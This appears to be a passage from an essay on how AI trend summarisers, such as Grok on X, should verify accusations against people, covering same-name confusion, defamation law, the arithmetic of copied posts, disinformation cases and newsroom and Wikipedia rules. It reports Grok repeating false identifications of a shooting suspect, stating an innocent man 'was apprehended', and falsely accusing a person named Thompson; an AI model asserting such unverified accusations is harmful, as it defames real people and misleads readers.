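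Banks face a closer version of this problem when they search the news for signs that a customer is involved in crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that reads ten search results about a person and produces a risk score from 0 to 1. Prolific computer scientists, chosen as unlikely to have committed financial crimes, averaged between 0.015 and 0.029 with three models. People under US sanctions averaged 0.73 to 0.86.

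This is a good separation, but it doesn't show that the system can distinguish two people with the same name. Well-known researchers probably fill the first page of results for their own names. The system also has the model rate its confidence that a document describes "a person named [NAME]". An article about a fraudster who shares the customer's name should get a high score. The system can add a birth date or an employer to the search, and it would be safer to have the model check whether the article matches those details too.

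### When readers can recognise someone without a name

American law requires a defamatory statement to be "of and concerning" the claimant. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a statement concerns the person its recipient believes it refers to, even if that belief is mistaken, as long as the mistake is reasonable. English courts likewise ask whether reasonable readers would take the words to refer to the claimant.

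A job and a place can be enough to identify someone, such as the head teacher of a village's only school. An accusation against an unnamed member of a small group, such as "one of the school's three teachers", may cast suspicion on the whole group.

Readers can also identify an unnamed person from facts they already know. In *Morgan v Odhams Press* (1971), a newspaper had reported that a gang kidnapped a young woman. The article named no kidnapper, but a man she had been staying with sued, saying it falsely suggested he was involved. Acquaintances had seen the two together. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the article did not need to contain anything pointing to him if reasonable readers who knew the other facts would make the connection.

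A publisher can be liable to someone it did not mean to write about. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), a newspaper had reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had gone to prison for bigamy. Another Harold Newstead of about the same age also worked in Camberwell and had not committed bigamy. The Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable to him, although the report was true of the first man. American law gives more protection to a publisher that makes such a mistake despite taking care, because the claimant must also show fault.

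Photographs add a complication because strangers can look alike. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), an advertisement for a pornographic website showed a woman who closely resembled the claimant. The English High Court accepted that readers might think it was her, but rejected her claim because a duty to check for lookalikes would restrict free expression too much. That ruling is unlikely to protect a platform that puts the wrong person's photograph beside an accusation. Removing a name from the summary also does little to help if the posts shown under it still contain the name.

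### Checks before joining two records

A system should first check whether a name could belong to more than one person. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers a well-known expert's public work, does this with one web search and one question to a language model. If the name is ambiguous, the user chooses the person, or the tool stops if no user is present. A trend summariser runs without a user, so when a name is ambiguous, it should leave out the uncertain facts.

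Before combining facts from two sources, the system should require them to match on an attribute besides the name, such as an employer or a street. The attribute has to come from the source posts or the pages they link to, because a model's memory may already contain the mix-up. It also has to describe the person in both sources. In the MacIsaac search, the town appeared next to the musician's name only because somebody had typed it there.

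Suppose hundreds of posts complain about Colin Threave, a vet in Ambleford who has stopped weekend appointments, and sixty more link to an old court report about Colin Threave, an accountant in Dunholt who went to prison for fraud in 2017. These are two different men, but the system has not distinguished between them.

| | The vet | The convicted man |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Colin Threave | Colin Threave |
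| Age in 2026 | In his fifties | In his fifties |
| Job | Vet | Accountant |
| Town | Ambleford | Dunholt |
| In 2017 | Running his surgery, according to a customer | In prison |

If eight adults in the country are named Colin Threave, the name alone gives a one in eight chance that the vet is the convicted man. The matching age raises it. If a fifth of the other seven are in their fifties, the probability is

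(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/5) ≈ 42%.

The second attribute has more than tripled the probability, but the match is still more likely to be wrong than right. If people with the same name were scattered at random, a shared town that is home to one adult in a thousand would have raised the probability to about 99%. But they aren't, since a father and son may share both a name and a town. The two Harold Newsteads shared a name, an age and a district. A system should therefore look for details that conflict as well as details that match. In the current example, the job, the town and the events of 2017 all suggest two men.

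The system should keep two records, with each fact attached to the post it came from. The sixty posts don't justify merging the records, since they may all repeat one user's guess, as happens when the wrong name spreads after an attack. The system also shouldn't fill gaps in one record from the other. If the court report includes a photograph and the vet's record has none, putting that photograph next to the summary would amount to accusing the vet of fraud, even if the text never mentioned it.

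The summary can then say that pet owners are criticising an Ambleford vet for ending weekend appointments, and leave out the conviction. This rule will sometimes separate records that belong to one person, so the summary will omit something true. If a later post links to a genuine decision by the veterinary regulator that names both the Ambleford surgery and the fraud conviction, the system has a reason to join the records.

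## Why many posts may amount to one source

If the sixty posts about the fraud conviction all repeat one user's guess that the vet is the convicted man, they amount to one source at most. The relevant number is how many sources are independent, meaning that their knowledge does not come from another source already counted. This is much harder to determine than the number of posts.

### The arithmetic of copying

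Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much copying matters. Suppose an accusation against a shopkeeper has a 1% chance of being true before anyone posts about it, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that people are five times as likely to make this accusation if it is true as if it is false. The first accuser then raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. A second, independent accuser multiplies the odds by five again, so with *k* independent sources the odds are 5^*k* to 99.

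| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No posts | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One source | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Two independent sources | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three independent sources | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| Ten thousand copies of one source | 5 to 99 | 5% |

A copy adds no evidence because someone who merely repeats a post would do so whether the accusation was true or false. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by one, and even ten thousand copies leave them unchanged. The 1% and the factor of five are only illustrations, and copies would add no evidence with other numbers either.

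Treating copies as independent sources can make very weak evidence look conclusive. Suppose an accusation has a 1% chance of being true, and each post repeating it is only 1.001 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One post leaves the probability at about 1%, but a system that multiplied the odds by 1.001 for each of ten thousand posts would put it above 99%.

Often nobody knows whether a second accuser is copying the first, and even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the value of a second source. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second accuser is copying, in which case they would post whether or not the accusation is true. If they are not copying, the chance that they post is 50% if the accusation is true and 10% if it is false. Their post is then 0.75 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.4, times as likely if the accusation is true, which raises the probability that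 it is true from 5% to about 6%. If the second accuser were certainly independent, the probability would rise to 20%.

Some people look a claim up before they repost it, so a claim that thousands have passed on has survived some checking. But those checks may not be independent. If everyone runs the same search and finds the same fake news site, their searches amount to a single check.

Agreement on an unusual detail is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two people who had never communicated both named the same obscure man as a thief, it would be a remarkable coincidence unless he had something to do with the theft. But copying would explain the agreement equally well, and on a social network it is usually the likelier explanation, especially when the wording matches.

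A large number of posts can still be good evidence. If forty people post photographs of a warehouse fire taken from different windows, each of them has seen the fire. Accusations against a person are rarely like this, because most people who know about a theft, for example, only heard about it.

A single false claim can appear many times. By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the US midterm elections across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). That is an average of more than 13 appearances per claim.

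### A fake broadcaster and a retired banker

A gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. The authorities named the suspect two days later. In the meantime, thousands of posts falsely identified the killer as a 77-year-old retired banker, who was at home in Toronto. One post had nearly 3 million views.

The false accusation appears to have started with one X account, which was called Fox 11 Reno. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the account had no connection with the Fox television station in Nevada. Until late 2024 it had used another username and posted only in Spanish. It was apparently meant to draw visitors to a phony website and so earn advertising money.

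Other users repeated the false claim and wrongly attributed it to "Fox". Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025), in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter’s identity in Charlie Kirk shooting*, quote a post with more than 992,000 views that credited the accusation to Fox News. The supposed source had changed from an obscure account to a national broadcaster, although nobody had learned anything new. A summariser that accepted these attributions without checking them could have listed "a local station", "Fox" and "Fox News" as three sources.

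The photograph was no better as evidence. Schenk (2025), of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, traced it to an older X post from an account in the banker's name, which Abels and colleagues date to 2020. People had apparently noticed that the banker resembled a man police detained after the shooting. Schenk found that the detained man had a distinctive chin dimple that the banker lacked. The detained man was not the killer either, so even a perfect match would have identified the wrong person.

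X's chatbot, Grok, then repeated the false accusation in some of its replies, including one that falsely stated that the banker "was apprehended at the scene". In other replies, it called the connection unconfirmed or discredited. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities released a name, but it does not report whom those posts named or mention any trend summaries. Grok eventually acknowledged a wrong identification, but posts with the wrong person's name and face were already circulating.

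These replies create a problem for a summariser that reads X, because a chatbot answer based on posts becomes a post itself, which users can quote as confirmation. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University told CBS News that people tend to see AI as less biased or more reliable than a stranger online, which may make them more willing to share its answers. A summariser should therefore trace a chatbot's answer to the material behind it, and give the answer no weight if it cannot.

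Posts from official accounts can be copies too. Grok also produced altered, "enhanced" versions of photographs that the FBI had released, and a sheriff's office in Utah reposted one of them. The office later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, with distorted clothing and facial features. An official statement about what the sheriff's deputies saw would be a new source, but this repost only copied an image in which AI had filled in details by guesswork.

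The fake Fox account later deleted its posts about the shooting. Anyone who looked only at the surviving posts would have found many copies and no original, and might have mistaken several early copies for separate reports.

### A hero who did not exist

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, hid behind a parked car, tackled one of the gunmen and took his gun. Within hours, many users were falsely crediting an IT specialist named Edward Crabtree, who seems to have been invented.

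The false name came from an article on a website called The Daily. Atkinson (2025) found in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* that someone had registered the site's address on the day of the attack. Its other news stories all linked to a single page about a supposed carbon emissions target. According to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a journalist at the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed that the photograph of the article's supposed reporter changed each time the page reloaded.

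Someone who read only the article would have had less reason to suspect it. It included an "exclusive" interview from a hospital bed and a quotation from the prime minister, both fabricated. A summariser could have taken the hero's job, his injuries and the prime minister's praise from three different posts, and the result would have looked well supported even though all three details came from the same page.

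Some details also matched the real man. The article described its hero as 43, the same age as al-Ahmed, with gunshot wounds to the shoulder and arm. According to his cousin, al-Ahmed had arm and hand wounds. Comparing the article with genuine reports would therefore have found several matches, none of which supported the name. The time of the attack was a better test, because the article put it at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, but it began at 6:40 p.m. on Sunday.

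Grok repeated the false name when users asked who the man was. This false story gave somebody credit, but a fake site could invent a culprit in the same way. That would be a serious problem for any real person with the invented name.

### Four accusers in one forged video

In October 2026, a one-minute video made to look like a report by the Cleveland television station WOIO falsely stated that four former staff members had accused Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. The four were accusers only in the video, so the allegations had a single forged source, though readers might reasonably think that four accusers are stronger evidence than one.

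Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) shows how the video was made. Its opening seconds came from a real 21 October broadcast about an attack ad against a candidate for governor. The forgers kept the first few words of the newsreader's introduction, then switched to an AI-generated voice. The time and temperature in the corner of the screen were the same in both videos. A search of the station's website found no report of any such allegations.

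Lead Stories also compared the times of the posts. An account named X_Global_tv shared the video at 6:58 p.m. UTC on 26 October, more than seven and a half hours before the post that Lead Stories had first set out to check. Someone who came across the later post could have thought the video originated with the account that posted it.

NewsGuard concluded from the video's format and the way it spread that it "appears to be" the work of Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. It also cited an anonymous research group that had reached the same conclusion. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that the same network was the likely source, MPR News reported. He found that accounts sharing the recent material had shared earlier Storm-1516 content. This evidence is circumstantial and weaker than the evidence that the story is false. A summariser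 could safely reject the allegations without knowing who made the video.

The denials were far fewer than the copies, but they carried more weight. A former intern whose picture appeared in the video told the Associated Press that any claims it attributed to her were "completely made up". Brown would probably deny an accusation whether or not it was true, so his denial alone would settle little. A supposed victim's denial is stronger evidence because it removes the accusation's source. A summariser that weighed posts by number would have wrongly favoured the copies.

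Storm-1516 seems to deliberately make one source look like several. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), by an anonymous author, summarises an analysis by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference. VIGINUM counted 77 of the group's operations between August 2023 and March 2025 and described a common three-stage route. First, a throwaway account or a stranger the group pays to pose as a witness posts the fake. Websites that look like news outlets then report it. Finally, Russian state media, embassies and allied networks spread it further.

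Linvill called this kind of process "narrative laundering" in CBS News coverage of a similar false claim in 2024. It could get an accusation past a summariser that required different types of source, because by the third stage the system would find an apparent witness, a news article and an official account, all passing on the same fake. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), writing for NewsGuard, found that just 30 of the group's false claims about France and Germany had reached hundreds of millions of viewers.

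### Whether replies can help

Reactions to posts may be more informative than the number of posts, an idea researchers have worked on for at least a decade. *Analysing how people orient to and spread rumours in social media*, a 2016 study in PLOS ONE, examined whole conversations instead of isolated posts. In RumourEval, a shared task held in 2019, research teams had to determine both whether a rumour was true and whether people supported it.

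The usual approach starts with stance, the position a reply takes towards a claim. A reply can support the claim, deny it, question it or merely comment. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*: a false claim that a footballer had Ebola attracted denials and questions as well as comments, while a true report of a shooting at a shopping mall drew mostly support and comments. They also note that arguments over false rumours tend to be more tangled, with support and denials following each other.

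Training software to use such patterns normally requires people to label the stance of every reply, which is expensive. Yang and colleagues' system needs only one label for each claim, which marks it as a true, false or unverified rumour, or as not a rumour. The software first arranges the posts as a tree that shows who replied to whom. A language model then writes an explanation of each reply's stance, which helps the software compare replies in different parts of the conversation.

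The system uses 16 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each combination of four possible verdicts and four stances. One classifier, for instance, detects false rumours paired with replies that deny them. The system then combines their outputs, giving more weight to the replies that seem most informative. It learns to label individual replies without being trained on labelled ones. Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three rumour datasets and two stance datasets from Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo.

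A summariser could treat a thread full of denials as a warning sign. Suppose such a thread is three times as likely when a rumour is false as when it is true. An accusation that had a 5% chance of being true would then have about a 2% chance. A thread without denials supports the accusation less than it seems to, because the people who know the truth may not have seen the post yet.

People who reply also copy each other. A hundred users who write "this is fake" may all have read the same fact-check, or may all be fans of the accused. If a popular teacher did steal from a school, loyal former pupils might fill the thread with sincere denials without knowing anything about the money. A system that learned from past rumours to trust denials would get this case wrong. It should check what a denier knows and how they know it, just as it does with an accuser.

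Long threads are another difficulty. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on the social network Truth Social, summarises earlier research which found that language models can reason about rumours from the surrounding conversation, but perform worse when it is long and highly structured. Many of the conversations that a trend summary has to cover are like this. The best models of late 2026 may cope better than those studied, but reading a thread more accurately would not supply knowledge that nobody in it has.

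### What Community Notes can add

Community Notes is X's crowdsourced fact-checking feature, which Meta and TikTok have imitated. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X attaches a note to a post only if people who have disagreed about other topics agree that it is helpful. This makes it hard for one political faction to push a note through by numbers alone, so it offers more protection than a count of likes or reposts.

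There is a good case for letting a summariser use these notes. Among thousands of volunteers, somebody may recognise an old photograph, live near the scene or know that a news site is fake. A note can also put a link to a police statement next to the accusation, where an automated system can easily find it. That would help when a sample of posts misses the denial, as with the shopkeeper falsely accused of stealing from a charity.

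Community Notes had close to ideal conditions after the Bondi attack. Indicator found 358 notes, written between 14 and 16 December, on the identity of the man who disarmed the gunman. On the day of the attack, more than 11% of all new notes were about him. The event attracted attention around the world, so X had plenty of people with differing views to rate the notes. Reputable sources also debunked the false name quickly, so volunteers did not have to investigate it themselves.

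Al-Ahmed disarmed the gunman at about 6:45 p.m., and the footage was on X about an hour later. By about 11 p.m., the television network 7News had identified him and experts had called The Daily a fake news site. For about three hours, users could watch the video and read a false name before anyone could cite these corrections. An AI writing a trend summary at 9 p.m. might have found many posts about the false hero and no reliable report to contradict them.

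X shows a note only after someone has written it and enough people with different views have rated it, which takes time. The lack of a note in the first hours is therefore no evidence that an accusation is true. A claim about a bus driver in a small town may never attract enough raters, so the lack of a note is no evidence in that case either.

Agreement between opponents makes political bias a less likely explanation for their ratings, but it does not show that either has independent knowledge of the event. Two people who disagree about taxes can both believe the same forged newscast. Many of the 358 notes about al-Ahmed may have relied on the same few news reports, so they should not be counted as 358 separate sources. A summariser should follow a note's link and assess the linked page. It should treat a note without a source as one more post, although such a note can be a good reason to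 hold a summary back.

### Tracing posts to their origin

Tracing starts with one precise claim. "The driver was drunk on Tuesday" and "the driver has been suspended" may have different origins, and evidence for the suspension would not prove that the driver was drunk. The system should collect the posts that make the same claim, including those that reword it or put it in a screenshot, and record where each poster says the claim came from.

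It should then put the posts in chronological order, using a single time zone. After the Bondi attack, some users falsely claimed that searches for one gunman's name had surged before the shooting. EBU Spotlight explains that Google Trends displays times in the viewer's time zone. The name had begun trending in Australia at about 9 a.m. GMT, more than an hour after the first reports of the shooting. A similar mistake could make a copy look older than its original.

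The earliest post the system can find may not be the original. The original may be gone, as with the fake Fox account's posts, or it may be on another platform. Archived pages can fill some of these gaps. If the system cannot establish where a group of similar posts started, it should count the whole group as one source at most, since assuming several would make the accusation seem better supported than anyone has shown it to be.

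Next, the system should open whatever the posts cite. If they credit a television station, it can search the station's website, as Lead Stories did in the Brown case. A missing report doesn't prove that the station never broadcast the story, but the system should not count the attribution until it finds the report. If the cited site is unfamiliar, it is worth checking when its address was registered. A site that claims to be a national newspaper but was registered on the day of the events it reports is a poor source for them. Once the system has confirmed that a source exists, it can apply newsrooms' further rules about which sources are good enough.

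A summary system should search for earlier copies of photographs and videos. After Kirk's death, a Facebook user falsely suggested that a video showed the suspect debating him. AAP's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods* found the original through a reverse image search. The video showed a different student at a debate in Oklahoma in April and had been online for months. Somebody had also flipped it left to right. A system that matches only identical files would treat the flipped version as a new video.

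Tracing a claim can also lead to a real person who has no first-hand knowledge of it. In 2024, NewsGuard traced the false online rumour that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets to its original sources. They admitted they had no first-hand knowledge, and one did not know the owner of the supposedly missing cat. The last step in any trace is therefore to check how the original source could know whether the claim is true.

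Suppose 4,000 posts accuse a school bus driver of driving drunk. The first is from a parent who says the driver smelled of alcohol, and another 2,999 repost it. A further 800 link to a local website whose article cites only that parent, and 198 quote a chatbot that relied on the article. Of the remaining two posts, one is from a woman who heard about it from a neighbour, who turns out to be the first parent. The other is from a man who says he smelled alcohol at a different stop, before the first parent had posted.

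The 4,000 posts therefore contain two sources, if the two parents had not spoken to each other. With the starting figures used earlier, the accusation has about a 20% chance of being true, so a summary that accused the driver would be wrong about four times out of five. A 20% chance is still a good reason for the school to speak to the driver that morning.

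## What newsroom checking rules require of a summarizer

A local reporter who heard that two parents had smelled alcohol on a school bus driver would ring the parents, the school and the driver before deciding whether there was a story. Large newsrooms have written rules for such checks. The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, both international news agencies, and the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, have published theirs. These rules depend on someone being able to contact the people involved, so a summariser that reads only posts cannot adopt them unchanged.

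### Checking a post before using it

Journalists start by trying to speak to whoever posted the material. Nieman Lab's *A look inside the BBC’s verification hub* (2012) calls this the golden rule of verification. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The AP’s digital news standards* (2013) reported that AP staff also contact the creators of posts. Someone who filmed a fire can describe the street and send the original file, while someone who copied the video usually can't.

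AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* bans quotations from social media posts "in which the real identity of the poster is unknown". *Social Media*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, calls for checking that news came from an authentic account. The account called Fox 11 Reno, which apparently started the false accusation against a retired banker, would have failed both checks.

A summarizer that followed AP's ban would lose much of its material, because many X users post under invented names. It could paraphrase those posts instead of quoting them, but that would satisfy the ban's wording while defeating its purpose, since readers would still get a claim from someone nobody can identify or question.

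The next step is to confirm where and when something happened. Poynter (2012) reproduced a note that AP had attached to an amateur video. In it, AP said that regional experts had compared the video's sound and pictures with known locations and events, and that the video was consistent with its own reporting, but warned that such material "cannot be absolutely verified". The BBC has used a vaguer on-air caution for footage that it believed genuine but could not fully authenticate, according to iMediaEthics' *BBC to Flag User-Generated Content it can't 'Fully Authenticate'*. AP's note is more useful because it lists the checks, so a reader can see which ones are missing. X's standard disclaimer on its Stories mentions no checks.

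*Use of social media content in broadcasting* (2020), from New Zealand's broadcasting regulator, the BSA, also asks broadcasters whether a picture taken from social media shows the person they are talking about, which matters a great deal to anyone accused of something.

Reuters (2012) encouraged its journalists to use social media, while warning that it could damage the agency's reputation for independence. EBU's *Eyewitness News Principles and Guidelines* (2020), from an alliance of public broadcasters, argues that news has to include material from people who witness events. Newsrooms treat a post as a lead and follow it up before publishing the story, a step often missing from trend summaries.

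### Second sources, approval and the right of reply

AP accepts information from an anonymous source only if it is vital to the story, can't be obtained any other way and comes from someone in a position to know it directly. A news manager must approve its use. AP normally holds the story while reporters look for another source, but in rare cases it accepts a single authoritative source.

The BBC's 2019 guidelines required a senior editor to approve a serious allegation that rested on one unnamed source. The Reuters handbook required a supervisor to approve a story based on one anonymous source, even if the story accused nobody. AP's approval requirement is the broadest, because it applies even when a story has several anonymous sources. The BBC has since replaced its 2019 guidelines. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that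 the new edition lists impartiality before accuracy and places more emphasis on how programme-makers should use AI.

None of these rules sets a number of posts that would be enough to confirm a claim. Copies of a post add no evidence, just as three reporters who rely on the same official have only one source.

All three organisations also give accused people a right of reply, which means journalists ask them for a response before publication and report it. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) requires reporters to make a real effort to reach anyone a story shows in a negative light and, if they fail, to explain in the story what they tried. *Standards of Practice*, from the American radio newsroom Marketplace, goes further and has journalists tell the audience how they tried to make contact, how often and for how long. The BBC's 2019 edition allowed programmes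 to skip the right of reply for a good editorial reason if a senior editor agreed.

Patricia Graham writes on the Canadian site J-Source that a reasonable time to wait for a reply depends on the circumstances. She describes a complaint from a provincial health department that a newspaper had given it too little time to answer a critical story. A health department has a press office, while a bus driver may be driving when the message arrives and may want to speak to a lawyer before answering.

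By these standards, Grok should not have reported that Thompson had yet to issue a statement, because it had never asked him for one.

### Suspects, victims and children

In 2021, AP stopped naming suspects in minor crime stories. Daniszewski explained in *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* that the agency usually reported the arrest and never returned to the case. It often didn't know whether prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the suspect. The story stayed online and could make it hard for the person to find work.

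The AP also stopped publishing police photographs in minor crime stories and linking to other outlets' stories that name the suspect. The Hill's *AP will no longer name suspects in minor crime stories* reported that the agency still names suspects in serious crimes such as murder, partly for public safety. Nieman Lab (2021) saw the change as a move towards the practice of some European countries, where reporters worry more about how publicity affects a suspect's life. German and Dutch newspapers, for example, often print only a first name and an initial.

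AP's reasoning applies even more strongly to trend summaries. A newspaper might follow up on a shoplifting case when it reaches court, but a summariser covers the case again only if it trends again, and shoplifting acquittals rarely trend. The rule on links is also hard for X to follow, because X shows users' posts under each summary.

AP generally does not identify people who say they have been sexually assaulted, unless they have chosen to speak publicly. It also generally does not name children who witnessed crimes or whom the authorities accuse of committing them. In England and Wales, the law gives people who report sexual offences lifelong anonymity. Posts often contain these names, so a summariser can break these rules just by repeating what a post says.

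### Rules for text that AI writes

AP told staff in its first AI rules, issued in 2023, to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". It later allowed some experiments, including Spanish translations of its stories. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* reported that each experiment had to start with an AP journalist's work and end with a journalist's edit.

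Under the standards AP (2026) released in July, AI can suggest headlines and story summaries much like those Grok makes for X, but AP journalists review and edit every output and remain responsible for verification. Reuters told its staff in 2023 that journalists would stay responsible for approving any content that relied on AI. In 2025 the BBC began a trial of AI summaries of its own articles, also with a journalist reviewing them. Reporters had already checked the facts in those articles, so the reviewer mainly had to compare the summary with the article. A reviewer of a trend summary would first have to find out whether the posts were true.

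Some publishers let AI text appear without prior review. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows this for products such as chatbots if they have clear safeguards, are "trained on verified material" and have editors who monitor them regularly. This is probably the most realistic standard for a platform that publishes summaries around the clock. A summariser that works only from unchecked posts would still violate at least the spirit of the requirement for verified material, however well editors monitored it.

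CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, reviewed three papers that together covered 97 newsroom policies. The policies focused more on what AI produces than on the systems themselves, and rarely gave practical guidance on third-party tools. A newsroom that bought stories from X through X's service for businesses might therefore find nothing specific in its own policy about how to check them.

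### Wikipedia's policy on living people

Wikipedia may be a better model for a summariser than a news agency, because its volunteer editors normally rely on what others have published and don't do their own reporting, such as phoning the person accused.

Wikipedia adopted its policy on living people in December 2005, after an anonymous user had falsely linked a retired newspaper editor to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The false biography had stayed up for about four months. Under the policy, editors must remove unsourced or poorly sourced contentious claims about living people "immediately and without waiting for discussion". Anyone who wants to restore a claim must show that it meets the site's standards.

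The policy rules out social media posts as sources about a living person, except for some posts by that person. An allegation about a public figure needs several reliable sources, and editors should include any denial. If the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime until a court has convicted them.

Newsrooms require similar evidence, but their reporters can gather it themselves. A Wikipedia editor who finds only posts has to leave the claim out. After the Bondi attack, this rule would have kept the false hero's name out of a 9 p.m. summary, but it would also have kept out the name of the real hero, al-Ahmed, until a reliable outlet published it. Delaying his name by two hours seems better than naming the wrong person.

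Wikipedia's editors usually remove a claim after it has appeared, so somebody may already have read it, and the rule works only if an editor notices the claim. A summariser should avoid both weaknesses by running the same test before publication. It would still repeat the mistakes of the newspapers it relies on, as Wikipedia does.

### What software can do with each rule

The table divides each rule into tasks. Those in the last column need someone who can exercise judgment and answer for the result, even though AI agents can already send emails and make calls.

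| Rule | Software can do | Software can only approximate | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the original poster | Find the earliest surviving copy and the account's history | Whether the account holder is who they claim to be | Questioning the poster |
| Confirm place and time | Search for older copies; compare times, weather and landmarks | Whether someone staged or altered the scene | Asking witnesses or local experts about doubtful cases |
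| Check that a picture shows the right person | Trace the picture's earlier uses | Whether two faces match | Showing it to someone who knows the person |
| Find independent sources | Group posts with the same wording, links or images | Whether two accusers influenced each other | Asking each accuser how they know |
| Check existing reports | Match the claim to fact-checks; detect an official statement | Whether these cover the same claim and person | Ringing the police or court when the record is unclear |
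| Seek a response | Find a public denial; send a message | Whether a reply is genuine | Contacting the accused, deciding how long to wait and following up the answer |
| Get senior approval | Stop the text and alert an editor | How serious the allegation is | Approving it and taking responsibility |
| Leave out suspects in minor cases | Remove names from the summary | Whether the crime is minor and anyone will report the outcome | Deciding on exceptions |
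| Protect victims and children | Detect stated ages and mentions of sexual offences | Whether other details identify someone | Judging consent and public interest |
| Review AI text | Compare each sentence with its sources | Whether the emphasis misleads | Editing and approving the text |
| Remove poorly sourced claims (Wikipedia) | Block a claim that has no approved source | Which unfamiliar sources are reliable | Settling disputes |

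Matching a claim to existing fact-checks is quick, takes few resources, and works well for old rumours that return. It helps little with a new accusation because fact-checkers need time to investigate, so the lack of a match, like the lack of a Community Note, is little evidence of whether the accusation is true.

Official statements need careful reading because they may not confirm the name given in posts. Suppose posts name a man as a burglar, and the police announce that they have arrested "a 34-year-old man" in the same town. The statement confirms an arrest but not the name, which may be somebody's guess. A summarizer could easily combine the two and write that police have arrested the named man.

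Older versions of Grok were poor at identifying the source of a text. In February 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked for each article's publisher, date and web address. Grok-3 identified the right article 21% of the time and got every detail right in only five cases. It gave 102 citations that led to error pages. Grok-3 is long out of date, and today's models would probably do much better. But Grok-3 also never declined to answer, and each of these newsroom rules works only if the summarizer stops when a check fails.

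Contacting the accused is hard to automate well, even though it looks like the easiest of the remaining tasks. X could message the person's account and wait an hour, but if the system has confused two people with the same name, it will send the allegation to the wrong one. The right person may have no account, or may reply with a sarcastic "yes, obviously I did it". A frightened teenager might admit to something untrue. A good reporter also checks the reply. If an accused bus driver says he was in hospital that day, the reporter rings the hospital or asks to see the discharge letter. A system that only added "the driver denies this" to its summary would skip that check and lose most of the value of contacting him.

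### When newsroom checks fail

Newsrooms make serious errors even with these rules. On 2 November 2012, the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast a man's false allegation that a leading Conservative politician from the Thatcher years had sexually abused him when he was a boy in a Welsh children's home. The man had been abused, but he had misidentified his abuser. *Newsnight* did not name the politician, but Twitter users did.

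Lawyers had advised on the report, and the programme had referred it to senior managers. An internal inquiry found that the staff had missed more basic checks. They had not shown the accuser a photograph of the politician or asked the politician for a response. A week after the broadcast, the accuser saw a photograph, said the politician was not the man and apologised.

The BBC apologised too and paid the politician £185,000, and its director-general resigned. The BBC paused *Newsnight*'s investigations and suspended joint productions with the outside organisation that had worked on the report. It also restored a single chain of command in its news division, because the inquiry had found that staff disagreed about who was responsible for the final decision.

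Senior approval failed here because the approvers relied on an investigation that lacked its most important check. A second AI model that reviews a trend summary using the same posts would have a similar problem. A platform that can afford only one human step should probably pay for contacting people rather than another layer of approval.

*Newsnight* had time to prepare its report, but Hermida (2013) notes that mistakes are more common and more serious in breaking news, when outlets have misidentified terrorism suspects. The rules also reflect what newsrooms aim for more than what they do. Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, an older study of how broadcasters and websites used material from the public, found that very few newsrooms had systematic procedures for verifying it. It would be unfair to compare the worst trend summaries with the best newsroom work.

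Still, the BBC could find out within days which check its staff had skipped and who had thought someone else was in charge. When Grok falsely accused Thompson, X gave no comparable public account of the error.

### Whether a summariser owes these duties

A platform could object that a trend summary describes a conversation, much as a pollster reports what voters think without checking whether they are right. A the summary can accurately report that thousands of people are discussing a rumour even if the rumour is false. Musk has posted that X's users "are the media now", as the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and on that view the users are responsible for checking.

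Journalists' duties are also partly voluntary. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, is revising its ethics code for the first time in 12 years because of AI and because many people now publish news independently. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) reports that the association wants the code to guide these "creator journalists" as well, but that nobody can enforce it. It seems odd to insist that a software company follow a code that newspapers can ignore.

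Another objection is that a platform required to check every trend by newspaper standards might publish no summaries, and users would then read the raw posts, including the accusations.

The comparison with a pollster works only while the summary reports what people think or say, as in "Fans are joking about Thompson's missed shots." "Authorities are investigating" is a claim about events, and no number of posts makes it true. Readers can't be expected to treat the summary as an opinion poll when they see a headline and a paragraph written as fact, and X's own documentation calls the product a "news story".

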